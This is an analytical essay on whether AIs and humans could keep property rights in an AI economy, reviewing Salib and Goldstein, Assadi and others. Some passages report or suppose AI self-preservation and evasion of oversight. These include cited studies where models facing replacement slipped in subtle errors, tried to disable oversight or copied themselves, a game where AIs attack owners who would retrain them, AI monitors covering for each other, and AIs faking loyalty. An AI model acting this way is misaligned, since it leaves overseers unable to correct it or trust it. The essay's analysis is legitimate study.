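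Trammell and Patel think that people could keep political power without being useful. Power can come from the ability to destroy things as well as to produce them, and new technology might spread the ability to destroy. They compare the problem to physical fitness, which people used to get from manual work and now have to get at the gym. Jan Kulveit answered that biological weapons mostly threaten humans, so a state that ran on machines would have less to fear from them. He added that if the threat did work, the state would have a reason to want fewer people around. His reply is convincing about weapons, which seem a poor way to protect people's income.

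*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts like that of Kulveit and colleagues for assuming that technology keeps advancing without interruption while people lose their power. Voters who saw their incomes disappearing might stop the process while they still could. In the 150-year example, however, they would be getting richer the whole time and might see no reason to stop it.

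### What happened to the aristocrats

Kulveit has said that few or no groups seem to have kept their political power after losing all their economic power. He gives Europe's aristocrats, whom Beren also cites, as an example of a group that lost both. When the Industrial Revolution began, the aristocrats owned most of the capital and ran most governments, and factories and railways needed enormous investments. Within 100 to 200 years they were a minor force almost everywhere, including in countries that had no political revolution.

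Britain is the best test because its aristocrats mostly kept legal title to their land. Other kinds of wealth outgrew it. In Piketty's estimates, farmland made up more than half of Britain's capital around 1700 and only a small part by 1910. Cheap American grain also cut farm rents from the 1870s onwards.

The landowners' political power lasted longer. Lord Salisbury governed from the House of Lords as prime minister until 1902. In 1909 the Lords rejected a budget that included new taxes on land. The government fought two elections over the issue, and in 1911 Parliament took away the Lords' power to block such bills. The top rate of tax on inherited estates rose from 8% in 1894 to 40% in 1919 and 80% in 1949, and many families sold land to pay it. This supports the view that political power eventually follows economic power, but it took several decades, and the two world wars caused much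 of the increase in tax.

Readers of Beren's essay disagreed about how the heirs fared. One said they are still very rich on average, and others replied that people notice the families that survived and forget the rest. Some did extremely well, such as the Grosvenors, who owned the fields that became Mayfair and Belgravia. Beren accepts that many descendants are probably better off than they would have been without the Industrial Revolution, since it is better to be moderately rich with modern medicine than to be a powerful lord without it.

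Aristocrats were a small minority and lost their power as more people got the vote. Humans would have an advantage over them, because humans would be the entire electorate unless they chose to let AIs vote. But humans would be at a serious disadvantage if their dividends ran out, because they could not get jobs, whereas a landowner's son could become a banker or marry an American heiress. The voters who taxed him also didn't think of him as a different kind of being, as AI voters might think of humans.

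### Advisers that owners cannot check

Owners who can't follow the economy would need AIs to manage their money. Trammell and Patel expect everyone with the same budget for advice to get equally good advice. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises an argument that goes further, in which everybody has equally good advisers and earns the same return, so today's inequality lasts forever. Both arguments assume that the advisers act in their clients' interests.

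An adviser can do harm without stealing, for example by favouring funds that pay it a commission or by recommending that owners sell voting shares a little too cheaply. If this lowers humans' annual return from 6% to 5%, their wealth grows 132-fold in a century instead of 339-fold, leaving them with 61% less than they would have had.

Owners would have trouble noticing if an adviser cost them one percentage point of return a year. If returns typically swing by 15 points from year to year, it takes about 900 years of records to show with reasonable confidence that the missing point isn't bad luck. Comparing the adviser's returns with a simple market index makes this much easier, but if the gap between the two typically varies by only 3 points, it still takes 36 years. The comparison would also be poor if most of the growth were in firms that the index left out.

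Beren points out that shareholders already have this problem with managers, who know and care far more about the company than a shareholder with tiny stakes in thousands of firms. He thinks humans could lose practical control of AI-run companies long before they lost ownership. Humans could hire a second AI to check the first, but that works badly if the two cover for each other, as with Mohseni's monitors.

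The problem would mostly disappear if people could build AIs that reliably served their owners. One reader of Beren's essay compared this to an industrial revolution in which the aristocrats had their own industrialists and workers, all devoted to making them richer. Humans would then keep most of the capital, unless it was taken by violence. Kulveit and colleagues don't think loyal AIs would be enough, because a company's AI could serve the company faithfully while the company lobbied for laws that left people worse off.

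### What might protect owners

The law could require AI advisers to put their clients' interests first, as it already requires of people who manage trusts. This fiduciary duty would help against crude abuses, such as hidden commissions, and a ban on advisers owning what they recommend would be fairly easy to enforce. The duty would help less against subtly bad advice, because a court would have to decide whether a loss came from bad advice or bad luck, and the judge might need an AI to explain the accounts.

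A constitution could cap all taxes on wealth at half of what the wealth earns. Humans in the example would then pay at most 5% of their wealth in tax each year and spend 4%, so their wealth would still grow by at least 1%. Requiring everyone to pay the same rate wouldn't be enough, since the 7% tax met that requirement. But constitutions change when enough people with power want them to. In 1895 the US Supreme Court ruled a federal income tax unconstitutional, and in 1913 an amendment allowed one. India's constitution guaranteed payments to the country's princes until an amendment ended them.

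Another idea is universal basic capital, in which everyone would own shares like any other investor instead of living on a monthly payment from the state. Imas worries that such payments would make people's basic needs depend on whoever is in power. Universal basic capital would help the many people who own nothing now, but Imas points out that it would take time to pay off and that it is hard to know which shares to hand out. Recipients would also depend on property rights instead of the state, so they would face the same dangers from taxes and bad advisers as other owners.

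The human share would stop falling if nobody could save faster than humans do. Trammell and Patel suggest requiring individuals to spend at a minimum rate, so that heavy savers' wealth doesn't outgrow everyone else's. If the law made the AIs in the example spend 4 points a year, as humans do, the human share would stay at 90% indefinitely. But spending is hard to define. Trammell and Patel expect some savers to disguise investments as purchases, and *Dos Capital* predicts immense waste as others destroy resources to meet the target.

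Kulveit and colleagues think that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. Beren proposes to prevent it from starting by banning AIs that pursue long-term goals of their own and can copy themselves, trade and cover their own expenses. These AIs could save more than humans. They are also the only ones with enough to lose for Assadi's deterrent to work, so a government would have to choose between Beren's ban and Assadi's property rights.

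## The legal case for giving AIs property and contract rights

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein would give AIs property rights. They start from a situation in which humans and AIs each have good reason to destroy the other, and argue that ordinary commerce, backed by courts, could make peace more profitable than conflict for both. Their argument doesn't depend on AIs fearing one another.

The argument applies to AIs that are roughly as capable as people, within a wide range. Their goals differ from what people want of them, they can predict how people will react, and they have some chance of winning a fight against people. The argument excludes much weaker AIs because people could simply switch them off, and much stronger ones because no law would restrain them.

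### Why each side would attack

Suppose an AI shares 40% of its owner's goals, and the owner could replace it with one that shares 80%. The owner would want to switch off or retrain the first AI, and the law would allow it. An AI that foresaw this would have a reason to stop the owner and anyone likely to help the owner. A limited attack would be risky for either side. An AI that killed one chief executive would face everyone else, and people who disabled an AI only temporarily could expect it to retaliate. Salib and Goldstein therefore define an attack as an attempt to put the other side out of action permanently. Each side's alternative is to ignore the other and pursue its own goals.

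| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AIs |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | AIs 1,000, humans 1,000 | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs ignore the humans** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | AIs 3,000, humans 3,000 |

If the humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If the humans ignore the AIs, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is therefore the AIs' dominant strategy, meaning it gives them a higher payoff whatever the humans do. The table is symmetrical, so the same is true for the humans. Both attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each by ignoring each other, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

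Salib and Goldstein made up the numbers, and only the ranking of the numbers matters. They assume that it is better to attack than to be attacked, and that a successful attacker ends up with more than it would have had in peace. If a one-sided attack destroyed so much that the attacker got only 2,500, each side would prefer to leave the other alone as long as it expected to be left alone too. They accept that other games are possible, and say they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

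There is some evidence that AIs would resist replacement. In two studies that Salib and Goldstein cite, researchers told AI models that systems with different goals would replace them. Some models then slipped subtle mistakes into their work, tried to disable their oversight, or tried to copy themselves to another server. The researchers designed these situations to test whether models would do such things, so the results don't show how often models would do them in ordinary use.

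The game treats all humans as one player and all AIs as another, so it leaves out any fear that AIs have of each other, which Assadi's argument relies on. The legal argument could therefore still work if the AIs acted as one, which would defeat Assadi's.

Threatening to punish AIs that attack would not change the outcome, because an AI that already expects its owner to delete it has nothing more to lose.

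### Why a promise not to harm AIs would not hold

Lawmakers could instead give AIs a right not to be harmed. Owners could no longer delete an AI or change its goals without its consent, but they could still make it work for them. Salib and Goldstein add this right to their game, in which humans now either exploit the AIs or leave them alone, and AIs either obey or attack. An AI that obeys while humans exploit it gets a payoff of 1,500, compared with 0 without the right, and the humans get 3,500 instead of 5,000.

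This produces a kind of peace. The AIs obey because they get 1,500 that way, more than the 1,000 they would get by attacking. The humans exploit them because they get 3,500 that way, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone. But the humans are safe only while they exploit the AIs. If they stopped, the AIs would do better by attacking, which would get them 5,000 instead of 3,000.

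The peace is also fragile. Suppose a one-sided attack yields 3,999 instead of 5,000. The humans must give the AIs more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, which leaves the humans with less than 2,999. The humans would then rather leave the AIs alone, and the AIs would attack. A right of this kind can work only if a one-sided attack yields more than 4,000, and nobody knows the true figure.

Salib and Goldstein's other objection is that AIs would not believe the promise. Anything the right gives AIs comes out of humans' share, so humans would be tempted to cut it back once they felt safe. An owner could also technically obey the law by not deleting an old model, while giving nearly all its computers to a successor. If AIs were becoming stronger, humans would have a reason to attack before their own position weakened further. AIs that expected humans to withdraw the right would be back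 in the first game, where they do better by attacking.

### Many small trades

Humans and AIs could not solve the problem by signing a contract not to attack each other. If an AI broke the contract and won, there would be no court left to enforce it and perhaps no humans left to sue. Courts can enforce smaller contracts, though. For example, an AI that needs computing power could offer to design a vaccine in exchange for it, and a court could enforce the agreement against either party.

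In Salib and Goldstein's example of a sale, the buyer values the goods at 6, the seller values them at 1, and the price is 3. Each party ends up with 3 if both keep the bargain and 1 if neither does. Without courts, a party that cheats an honest partner gets 5 and leaves the partner with nothing, so both would cheat. With courts, a party that cheats an honest partner has to pay damages and legal costs, and each ends up with 2. Each party then does better by keeping the bargain, because it gets 3 instead of 2 if the other is honest and 2 instead of 1 if the other cheats.

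Contract rights alone would be of little use to an AI. If it could not own property, anyone could take what it had earned, and if it could not sue for harm, people could threaten to destroy it unless it accepted their terms.

Salib and Goldstein illustrate the second danger with the Portuguese Inquisition, quoting the historian Pieter Emmer. Inquisitors targeted rich merchants of Jewish descent and kept their assets. Foreign merchants then became reluctant to deal with any Portuguese merchants, because they could not recover a loan if the Inquisition had jailed the borrower. This is better evidence for part of Assadi's argument than most of the cases he uses, since robbing one group did hurt trade for others. But the damage didn't stop the robbery, and according to Emmer, the king and the nobility could do little about the Church's policies.

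Each round of trade earns a side only 3, while a successful attack brings 5,000. But an attack ends the game, and without one the two sides can keep trading. From round 1,667 on, a side's total earnings from trade are at least 5,001, more than a successful attack would bring.

Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting, and say in a footnote that including it would generally just mean more rounds. That isn't right if each round counts for a fixed fraction δ of the one before, as in the repeated game earlier. An income of 3 per round then adds up to at most 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. If δ is 0.999, all future trade is worth at most 3,000, and no number of rounds is enough.

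This condition is easier to meet when the two sides trade more often. With one round a day, they could discount the future by almost 20% a year and still prefer peace, but with one round a week the limit is about 3%. Roughly, the yearly gain from trade, as a share of what an attack would bring, has to be larger than the yearly discount rate.

Two other assumptions in the model favour peace. The first is that the prize for an attack stays at 5,000 forever, although trade makes both sides richer and so leaves more to steal. The second, which Salib and Goldstein acknowledge is necessary, is that nobody knows when trade will end. If both sides knew that humans would have nothing left to sell after a certain date, each would want to attack shortly before that date, and then earlier still to attack before the other did.

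Even if trade is worth more than 5,000, peace is not certain. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, because it gets 1,000 instead of nothing, so mutual attack remains an equilibrium. The table shows how much trust peace requires if the other side will either attack at the start or never attack.

| Expected rounds of trade | Value of trade | Trading is better if the chance of being attacked is below |
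|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 0.1% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 3,334 | 10,002 | 83% |

At 1,667 rounds, the two sides would need almost perfect trust. Salib and Goldstein think the law could help create it. A government that gave AIs enforceable rights would show that it meant to trade, because it would be giving something up. Each successful contract would be further evidence.

Salib and Goldstein also cite research on people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade between countries to peace as studies finding the opposite. This is reasonable evidence that trade makes conflict less likely, but the people in these studies all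 had something to offer each other.

### Whether people would have anything to sell

Salib and Goldstein say that AI rights would not make humans safer if humans had nothing to offer. They think AIs might buy resources from people for a while, but that this would protect people only until they had sold the resources.

Rent doesn't solve this problem, because an AI that took the retired bus driver's parking spaces could use them without paying rent. Work is different, because an employer who kills or drives away a worker loses that worker's labor.

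Salib and Goldstein mention that humans could make property more like work in this respect by building a system that would destroy valuable resources if AIs took over. The Soviet "Dead Hand" system could similarly have launched missiles after the country's leaders had died. A system for destroying resources would have to survive AIs' attempts to disarm it, and people would have to accept the risk of setting it off by accident.

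The legal argument therefore depends on whether human work will keep its value. Salib and Goldstein expect people to remain better than AIs at some tasks for longer than many assume, perhaps because robots lack sensitive hands or because data on some jobs is hard to get. But they think AIs will probably eventually surpass people at everything.

People could still find work after that because of **comparative advantage**, which means being able to do a job while giving up less than someone else would. In Salib and Goldstein's example, Alice is a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge $300. Alice is twice as fast, but half an hour of her time is worth $500, so she saves $200 by hiring Betty.

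The economist Noah Smith has argued that humans could be in Betty's position. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers. It is better than people at maintaining its own servers, but it would rather spend its resources on primes, so it pays people to do the maintenance.

Alice hires Betty because Alice can't do both jobs at once. Unlike Alice, an AI can copy itself and do both, so its time isn't scarce. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this and say that AIs are more likely to run short of chips or electricity.

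Suppose a server rack needs repairing. A person would take ten hours. A robot would take one hour, but the AI would have to control it with a chip it was using to search for primes. If an hour on that chip is worth $500 to the AI, it would gain by paying a person anything up to $500 for the job, or $50 an hour. If factories then made so many chips that an hour on one was worth only $2, the AI would pay at most 20 cents an hour. The person has a comparative advantage in both cases, but couldn't live on the wage in the second.

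The argument also depends on what AIs are short of. An AI short of computer chips could pay workers in food and electricity, because people don't need chips to live. An AI short of energy, which people do need, would do the repair itself, since it would use less energy than the worker does. Salib and Goldstein accept that it might then seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

They think a more capable AI could solve an energy shortage by inventing fusion power, leaving chips as the scarce resource. But the AI could presumably get better at making chips too. They are right that human work can keep some value however capable AIs become. That doesn't show that the pay would cover a person's food, or that the work would be worth enough to AIs to keep them from robbing people.

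For example, suppose humans own 60% of all wealth, their work is worth 1% of all wealth to AIs each year, and AIs discount the future by 5% a year. All future human work is then worth 20% of all wealth to the AIs. By destroying the humans, the AIs would gain 60% and lose that 20%, so they would hold back only if the conflict cost them more than the net gain of 40%.

### Who would pay to train an AI that keeps its wages

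Assadi doesn't rely on comparative advantage, because he argues that AIs would respect human property to protect their own. He still wants AIs to have the right to refuse work and demand wages. Salib and Goldstein take an AI's goals as given, but *The case for AI property rights* argues that wage rights would give companies a commercial reason to build AIs with better goals. A company would recover the cost of training an AI only if the AI chose to hand over some of its earnings, and Assadi thinks only an AI aligned with its maker would do so.

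Companies might have little reason to build an AI that could keep its wages. Filan had earlier raised this with Salib, and Assadi remembered Filan asking whether the idea was secretly a proposal to pause AI. Assadi more or less accepts this description. He expects companies to continue if they know how to train AIs that willingly pay them back and to stop if they don't, in which case he thinks a pause would be good.

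Filan's second objection, which is harder to answer, is that a company that can train an AI to give away its wages can presumably train it to do whatever else the company wants, including leaving people's property alone. Property rights would then add little to human safety. Assadi agreed that his scheme would have little point if companies could be sure of keeping this ability forever. He expects the first AIs to be easy to align. But he thinks the values of later AIs will drift from theirs, because people and AIs will keep copying whichever systems do best, and because an AI's values aren't stored separately and can change along with the rest of it. Alignment would protect people at first, and property rights would take over as it weakened.

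This answers the second objection well, but it limits the benefit that Assadi claims for wages. Companies would have a reason to align the AIs whose training they paid for. But by the time AI values had drifted, other AIs might be paying for the training, and they would want the AIs they created to repay them rather than humans.

The two parts of Assadi's proposal also conflict. An AI that willingly gives away everything it earns has no savings, so it has little to lose if property rights collapse. As companies get better at training generous AIs, fewer AIs will have a personal stake in preserving those rights.

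Assadi suggested a compromise in which the company that made an AI would own a minority share of its earnings, or the law would require the AI to pay its maker a fixed portion. Filan found this more convincing than relying on an AI's goodwill. The AI would keep the rest, so it would also have something to lose.

A fixed portion covers a company's training costs only if its AIs earn enough. As Assadi understands it, training a model costs about as much as running it over its lifetime, so suppose training and running each cost $100 million. If all copies of the model together earn $300 million, $200 million is left after running costs, and the company needs half of that to break even. If they earn $220 million, it needs 83% of what is left. If they earn $150 million, even the whole surplus won't cover training. Since AIs are cheap to copy, competition could easily push their earnings down that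 far. A company would probably need some control over copying to prevent this. Calling an AI's earnings "wages" overstates its freedom if it can't decide whether to copy itself.

Assadi and Filan also considered whether somebody might build an AI just to trade with it. An AI that cured cancer would help people even if it kept everything it was paid. But the company that built it would pay for all the training and get only a small part of the benefit, and both men doubted that this would be enough reason to build it. Assadi compared the training cost to a signing bonus for a new employee, and said he would be surprised if any signing bonus had ever been half of someone's total pay.

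Filan asked why companies would need wages as an incentive when the danger of a revolt should already make them careful. Assadi's reply, the best part of his case, is that a revolt would hurt everybody, so a company that takes risks bears only some of the harm. He compared this to Virginia after Nat Turner's slave rebellion of 1831, when the legislature debated abolition and someone likened slavery to tiger farming, which might make the owners money while endangering their neighbours. If AIs had wage rights, a company that made its AI slightly better aligned would earn slightly more.

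However, the company would earn more from AIs that pay, whether or not those AIs are safe. An AI with hostile goals could hand over its wages for years because this got it copied and trusted. *Consider granting AIs freedom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that rights would reduce AIs' incentive to deceive people. That seems right about AIs hiding their goals. At present, an AI that admitted to having its own goals could expect retraining, and an AI with rights would have less to fear from honesty. But if developers built only AIs that seemed eager to pay them back, AIs would have a new reason to fake that eagerness.

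The proposal would also take property from existing owners. Filan pointed out that people can't own AIs that own themselves. Assadi replied that people could still own land, data companies, chip makers and the firms that make AIs, and compared the change to the end of slavery. But shares in an AI company would be worth much less if the company didn't own its AIs. A household that lived on those shares could lose most of its income because of a law meant to make property safer. Giving the company part of its AIs' earnings would reduce this loss but not remove it.

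### AIs as rich neighbours

A reader on LessWrong asked whether sufficiently capable AIs with property rights would soon own everything. Salib and Goldstein replied that this depends on whether people keep an advantage in producing some things. They also pointed to what economists call cost disease. As factories became more productive in the twentieth century, their goods became cheaper, and manufacturing shrank as a share of the economy. If AIs made most goods very cheap, the few services that still needed people could likewise make up much of all spending. But this wouldn't happen if AIs could provide those services too, or if buyers switched to something cheaper.

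Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* argues that property and contract rights for AIs would lay the groundwork for better economic outcomes. It suggests that growth could leave people in 2100 looking back on us as people in 1975 looked back on 1800. But the post attributes this growth to large numbers of AI workers, which companies could use without letting them own anything.

Humans might also confiscate what AIs had earned, for instance through taxes that AIs couldn't vote against. Salib and Goldstein reply that foreign companies and non-citizens often can't vote either, yet few governments tax them so heavily that their property becomes worthless, because they would then stop doing business in the country. The oil nationalisations of the 1970s showed that this protection lasts only while the government needs the owner.

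An AI that still works could refuse to work for a government that robbed it, but an obsolete AI would have no labor to withhold. If humans took its savings, they would set the precedent that Assadi hopes AIs will avoid.

The most serious objection is that AIs could use their money against people. They could buy computers to make themselves more capable, or buy weapons and political influence. Salib and Goldstein answer that an AI able to win a war would still have reason to start one only if it expected to gain more from fighting than from trading. As in Powell's account of war, both sides can do better by making a deal because war destroys resources. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, so each can expect only 40% of the original total from fighting.

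Humans would do worse in the same calculation if AIs had spent their earnings on improving their odds of winning a war. If AIs had a 90% chance of winning, war would be worth 72% to them and 8% to humans. Both sides would still prefer some divisions to war, but humans could end up with as little as 8%. AIs' earnings could therefore lead to people losing most of what they own even if no war started.

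Salib and Goldstein also argue that where rights make a difference, they are more likely to reduce danger than to add to it. They set aside the strongest AIs, which would win with or without rights, and the weakest, which people can control. The difficult case is an AI that is harmless now but would be dangerous if it had money. Salib and Goldstein say that such an AI was probably never weak, since it could already persuade people to fund it or copy itself across the internet. That depends partly on how "weak" is defined. An AI that could raise money by trickery might still fail or get caught, and a legal bank account would make its task much easier.

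For this reason, Salib and Goldstein would withhold some rights. AIs would have no right to make themselves more capable, because a sudden jump in power could make humans regret the bargain. They would have no right to copy themselves freely, since many copies working together might no longer need to trade. They would not have full privacy rights, because people need to know how strong AIs are to avoid fights caused by misjudging their strength. Salib and Goldstein don't take a firm position on whether AIs should vote.

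Salib and Goldstein would also make an AI's property and contract rights depend on its behaviour. An AI that used its wealth to become more dangerous to people could lose that wealth. They consider this penalty, which is possible only because the AI owns something, a major advantage of their proposal. It would work for as long as somebody could find out what the AI had bought and take its money away.

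## What courts and states need to enforce property against AI agents

A judge can order that money be taken from an AI that has broken the rules, but somebody then has to carry out the order. Many economists explain why anybody would by looking at what people expect one another to do. Many lawyers start from the state, which defines the owner's rights and sends officials to enforce them. In an economy full of AI agents, the officials and bystanders might also be AIs.

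### Why ink on paper changes behaviour

During the 1973 oil crisis, Germany imposed a speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour, and drivers slowed down. In *Why some laws are obeyed, and some are almost ignored*, an extract from his book *The Republic of Beliefs*, the economist Kaushik Basu asks why "ink on paper" should make a driver slow down, or make a traffic warden chase the drivers who don't.

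The usual way to enforce a rule is to fine people who break it. Basu illustrates this with a prisoner's dilemma in which two people can each obey a rule or break it. They get 7 each if both obey and 2 each if both break it. If only one breaks it, that person gets 8 and the other gets 1, so breaking the rule is better whatever the other does. A fine of 2 reduces the 8 to 6 and the 2 to 0, which makes obeying better in both cases.

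But someone has to impose the fine, so Basu adds a third player with their own payoffs, whom we can think of as the traffic warden.

| What the two drivers do | Warden's payoff without fining | Warden's payoff with fining |
|---|---|---|
| Both obey | 0 | 1 |
| At least one breaks the rule | 2 | 1 |

This game has two equilibria. In one, the warden is ready to fine and both drivers obey. In the other, both drivers break the rule and the warden leaves them alone, because fining them would give the warden a payoff of 1 instead of 2. Passing a law doesn't change these payoffs. Basu argues that a law works by making one equilibrium a focal point, so it can only produce behaviour that was already possible without it.

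If he is right, a statute requiring AIs to respect human property would achieve nothing unless respecting it was already an equilibrium for the AIs, including any working as police or bailiffs. AIs could also stop respecting human property while the statute was still law, if each came to expect that the others would no longer enforce it.

### Victims who punish together

In *What is Law?* (2011), Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast model a market with no central enforcer, where customers can punish a dishonest seller only by refusing to buy.

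Suppose two buyers each pay the same seller 10 a month in advance. An honest delivery costs the seller 6, leaving a profit of 4. Occasionally, the seller can save the 6 by sending one buyer something worthless. The seller values next month's money at 0.9 times this month's. If only the cheated buyer stays away next month, the seller loses profit worth 3.6 today, which is less than the 6 gained by cheating. If both buyers stay away, the loss is 7.2, and cheating is no longer profitable. Deterring the seller therefore requires the other buyer to stay away too, despite having lost nothing.

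Joining the boycott is in the second buyer's own interest. Suppose the goods are worth 15 to each buyer at a price of 10, and the seller could cheat each of them in a fifth of all months. A buyer cheated that often gains an average of 2 a month, because 0.8 × 15 − 10 = 2. If the threat of a joint boycott keeps the seller honest, the buyer gains 5 a month. A buyer who stays away for a month gives up 2, but the extra 3 in every later month is worth 27 today.

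But the buyers may disagree about what counts as cheating. A late delivery could ruin one buyer and make no difference to the other. Hadfield and Weingast therefore add a public body that classifies each delivery as wrongful or not but can't punish anyone. Their examples include English common law, village elders and the Dutch merchants' guild. The body's rules don't have to match a buyer's own view closely. With the numbers above, a buyer gains by joining the boycott if the rules cover as little as 7.4% of the wrongs that buyer cares about, since 7.4% of 27 is 2. A buyer who starts the boycott a month before the other joins needs the rules to cover about 16%, or 31% if there is only a 50% chance that the other will join.

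The system continues because joining a boycott shows that the rules still suit the buyer who joins. If a buyer doesn't join, the others conclude that the rules no longer suit that buyer, and they stop expecting joint boycotts to work, so the seller no longer fears one.

An AI might therefore help to punish a wrong done to a human. If it stayed out, others might conclude that it had given up on the rules, and it would lose their protection too. Assadi's argument is similar, but there the danger comes from the precedent a robber sets rather than from a bystander's inaction.

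Hadfield and Weingast also describe a case that is much worse for humans, in which there is a third buyer whose help the other two don't need. The rules then don't have to protect the third buyer, who could be a peasant in a market where the other two are elites. Humans would be in the peasant's position if AIs did nearly all the buying. They might not be in that position early on, because they would still spend enough for sellers to miss their business.

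An AI that stays out of a boycott also doesn't endanger itself if everyone assumes it just doesn't care about humans. The AIs could make this clear by having the public body announce that wrongs against humans no longer count. They could then all stop punishing those wrongs at the same time, without casting doubt on the other rules. So who ran the courts and the legislature would matter even in a world without police.

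A boycott also deters a large theft only if many customers join. In the example, each absent customer costs the seller 3.6 a month, so more than 1,000 would have to stay away to make a theft of 3,600 unprofitable within a month.

### Property as power over other people

In *Property and Sovereignty*, the philosopher Morris Cohen (1927) described property as a relation between an owner and other people, rather than between an owner and a thing. The law allows the owner to exclude others from the thing, so if they need it, the owner can set terms. In his biblical example, Jacob has to serve Laban because Laban controls the daughters and cattle that Jacob wants.

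Cohen also argued that property law determines who gets goods that don't exist yet. When a court rules that a gas company may earn 6% on its investment, it gives the company a claim on what other people will produce later. He compared this to a power to tax. The retired bus driver has such a power over anyone who wants to park behind the flats. His income depends on the state continuing to grant him that power, and he gives the people who park there nothing they couldn't have without him.

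Cohen didn't think this made private property wrong, since some compulsion may be necessary for civilised life. But he thought owners' power needed the same kind of justification as a government's. Humans who owned most of an AI economy might struggle to justify that power to AIs that did all the work. The argument also counts against letting AIs own property, because an AI that owned most of the housing in a town would have power over its residents.

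Later writers have disagreed about how far to take the comparison. Merrill, in *Property and Sovereignty, Information and Audience*, agrees that property and political rule are alternative ways of governing, but argues that what owners want from the state depends on whom they are dealing with. They want its help in dealing with strangers and trading partners, but have more reason to want it to stay out of their dealings with neighbours and people with whom they share property. An unknown software agent would be a stranger, so on his argument owners would want the state's help in dealing with it. Ripstein, in *Property and Sovereignty*, warns against treating either idea as a model for the other, because owners and governments have authority over different matters.

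The division between economists and lawyers isn't strict. Cohen himself defended long possession partly because it creates expectations in the possessor and in others, which is close to Basu's view of law in general. The nineteenth-century jurist John Austin defined law as the commands of a sovereign whom people habitually obey. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replaced commands with rules, but Basu complains that neither man properly explained why people obey. Hadfield works in both law and economics, and in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014) she and Weingast criticise social scientists who equate law with a government strong enough to enforce its rules.

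Readers of Cohen would worry that a state under AI influence might stop backing human owners, while readers of Basu would worry that AI officials might stop acting on laws that nobody had repealed.

### Which agent, and whose act

Suppose a software agent advertises the bus driver's twelve parking spaces to commuters, collects 3,000 in rent and keeps it. To recover the money, the driver first has to find out whom to sue.

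States have long made people easy to find. Hadfield and Koh trace this back to the fourth century BCE, when the Qin dynasty imposed surnames to tax and conscript people. In ancient Athens, only registered citizens could own land or go to court over a contract. Nobody has built a comparable system for AI agents. Unlike a person, a model can run as thousands of copies, and a copy can disappear when its job is done. The driver could try to sue the model, the copy that placed the advertisement, or whoever controls the account that received the rent. Suing whoever controls the account is the most useful option, because the account leads to the money. A register that tied every account and signing key to a responsible party would help him even if it couldn't show which copy the scheme came from.

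A register could also record how each agent had behaved, but Hadfield and Koh point out that permanent records have drawbacks. An agent that once broke a contract by accident might never get work again, and customers might all choose the few agents with long, clean histories. Agents might also falsify their records. In a model by Harry Pei that Hadfield and Koh cite, players can manipulate their records, and cooperation always breaks down if the players are long-lived but can sometimes survive if they last for a medium length of time. This poses a problem for Assadi's argument, which needs AIs to live long enough to care about the safety of their savings.

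Once the driver has found the AI agent, he has to show that somebody is responsible for what it did. Hadfield and Koh note that the law rarely makes people pay for harm they could neither foresee nor prevent. Someone who acts through a human agent is normally liable only for acts within the authority the agent had or appeared to have. If a user told the AI agent to "go make $1 million", it isn't clear whether renting out a stranger's parking spaces was within its authority.

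Courts and legislatures have so far been unsympathetic to people who blame their software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal called this a remarkable submission and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars. Under a California law in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they didn't cause the harm or weren't at fault.

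*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that most legal duties apply to persons, so an AI that does something illegal on a human's behalf may not itself have broken any law. The main danger it describes is the "AI henchman", an agent loyal to its user and indifferent to the law. The paper proposes giving AIs legal duties without giving them the rights of persons. Developers would have to build agents that refuse to break important laws, even when their users tell them to.

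A law-following agent would help the driver more than a lawsuit, because it would not have taken his rent in the first place. But it would protect only what the law counted as his. If the legislature taxed his spaces at 95% of what they were worth to a data centre, the agent would help collect the tax.

### Assets and penalties

If the agent's user or maker is liable for paying the driver, the driver can pursue them for the money in the ordinary way. If the agent is a legal person and is itself the one liable, the driver can recover only what the agent owns.

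Even a severe penalty may not deter an agent that has too little money to pay it. Suppose an agent can gain 3,000 by stealing, and courts catch half of all dishonest agents and order each one to pay 10,000. The expected cost of stealing is then 5,000, which is more than the gain. But if the agent has only 4,000, a court can't take more than that, so the expected cost falls to 2,000, which is less than the gain. The expected cost is lower still if the agent can send its money to another copy of itself before the judgment. A state could require agents to carry insurance or keep a minimum sum on deposit, as many states require of car drivers and banks.

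In *Of, for, and by the people*, Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant (2017) think that legal personhood for AI would make it too easy to leave victims unpaid. Their article appeared when the European Parliament was considering a form of "electronic personality" for robots. They accept that lawmakers could create such a status, since legal personhood is a bundle of rights and duties that doesn't depend on being human. But they warn that people could avoid liability by putting risky activity in an AI person's name and the profits in their own. They compare this with the International Tin Council, which governments had set up to steady the price of tin. It ran out of money in 1985, and English courts held that its creditors could not make the member governments pay.

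People can already use companies to shield themselves from liability, and courts have ways of dealing with this, such as sometimes making the owners of a sham company pay its debts. Refusing personhood to AI agents also doesn't guarantee that a victim gets paid. If the agent's user is broke or anonymous, the victim gets nothing from the user, whereas an agent with its own money might be able to pay something. The objection by Bryson and colleagues is strongest where a rich and identifiable company would be liable if the AI were not a person.

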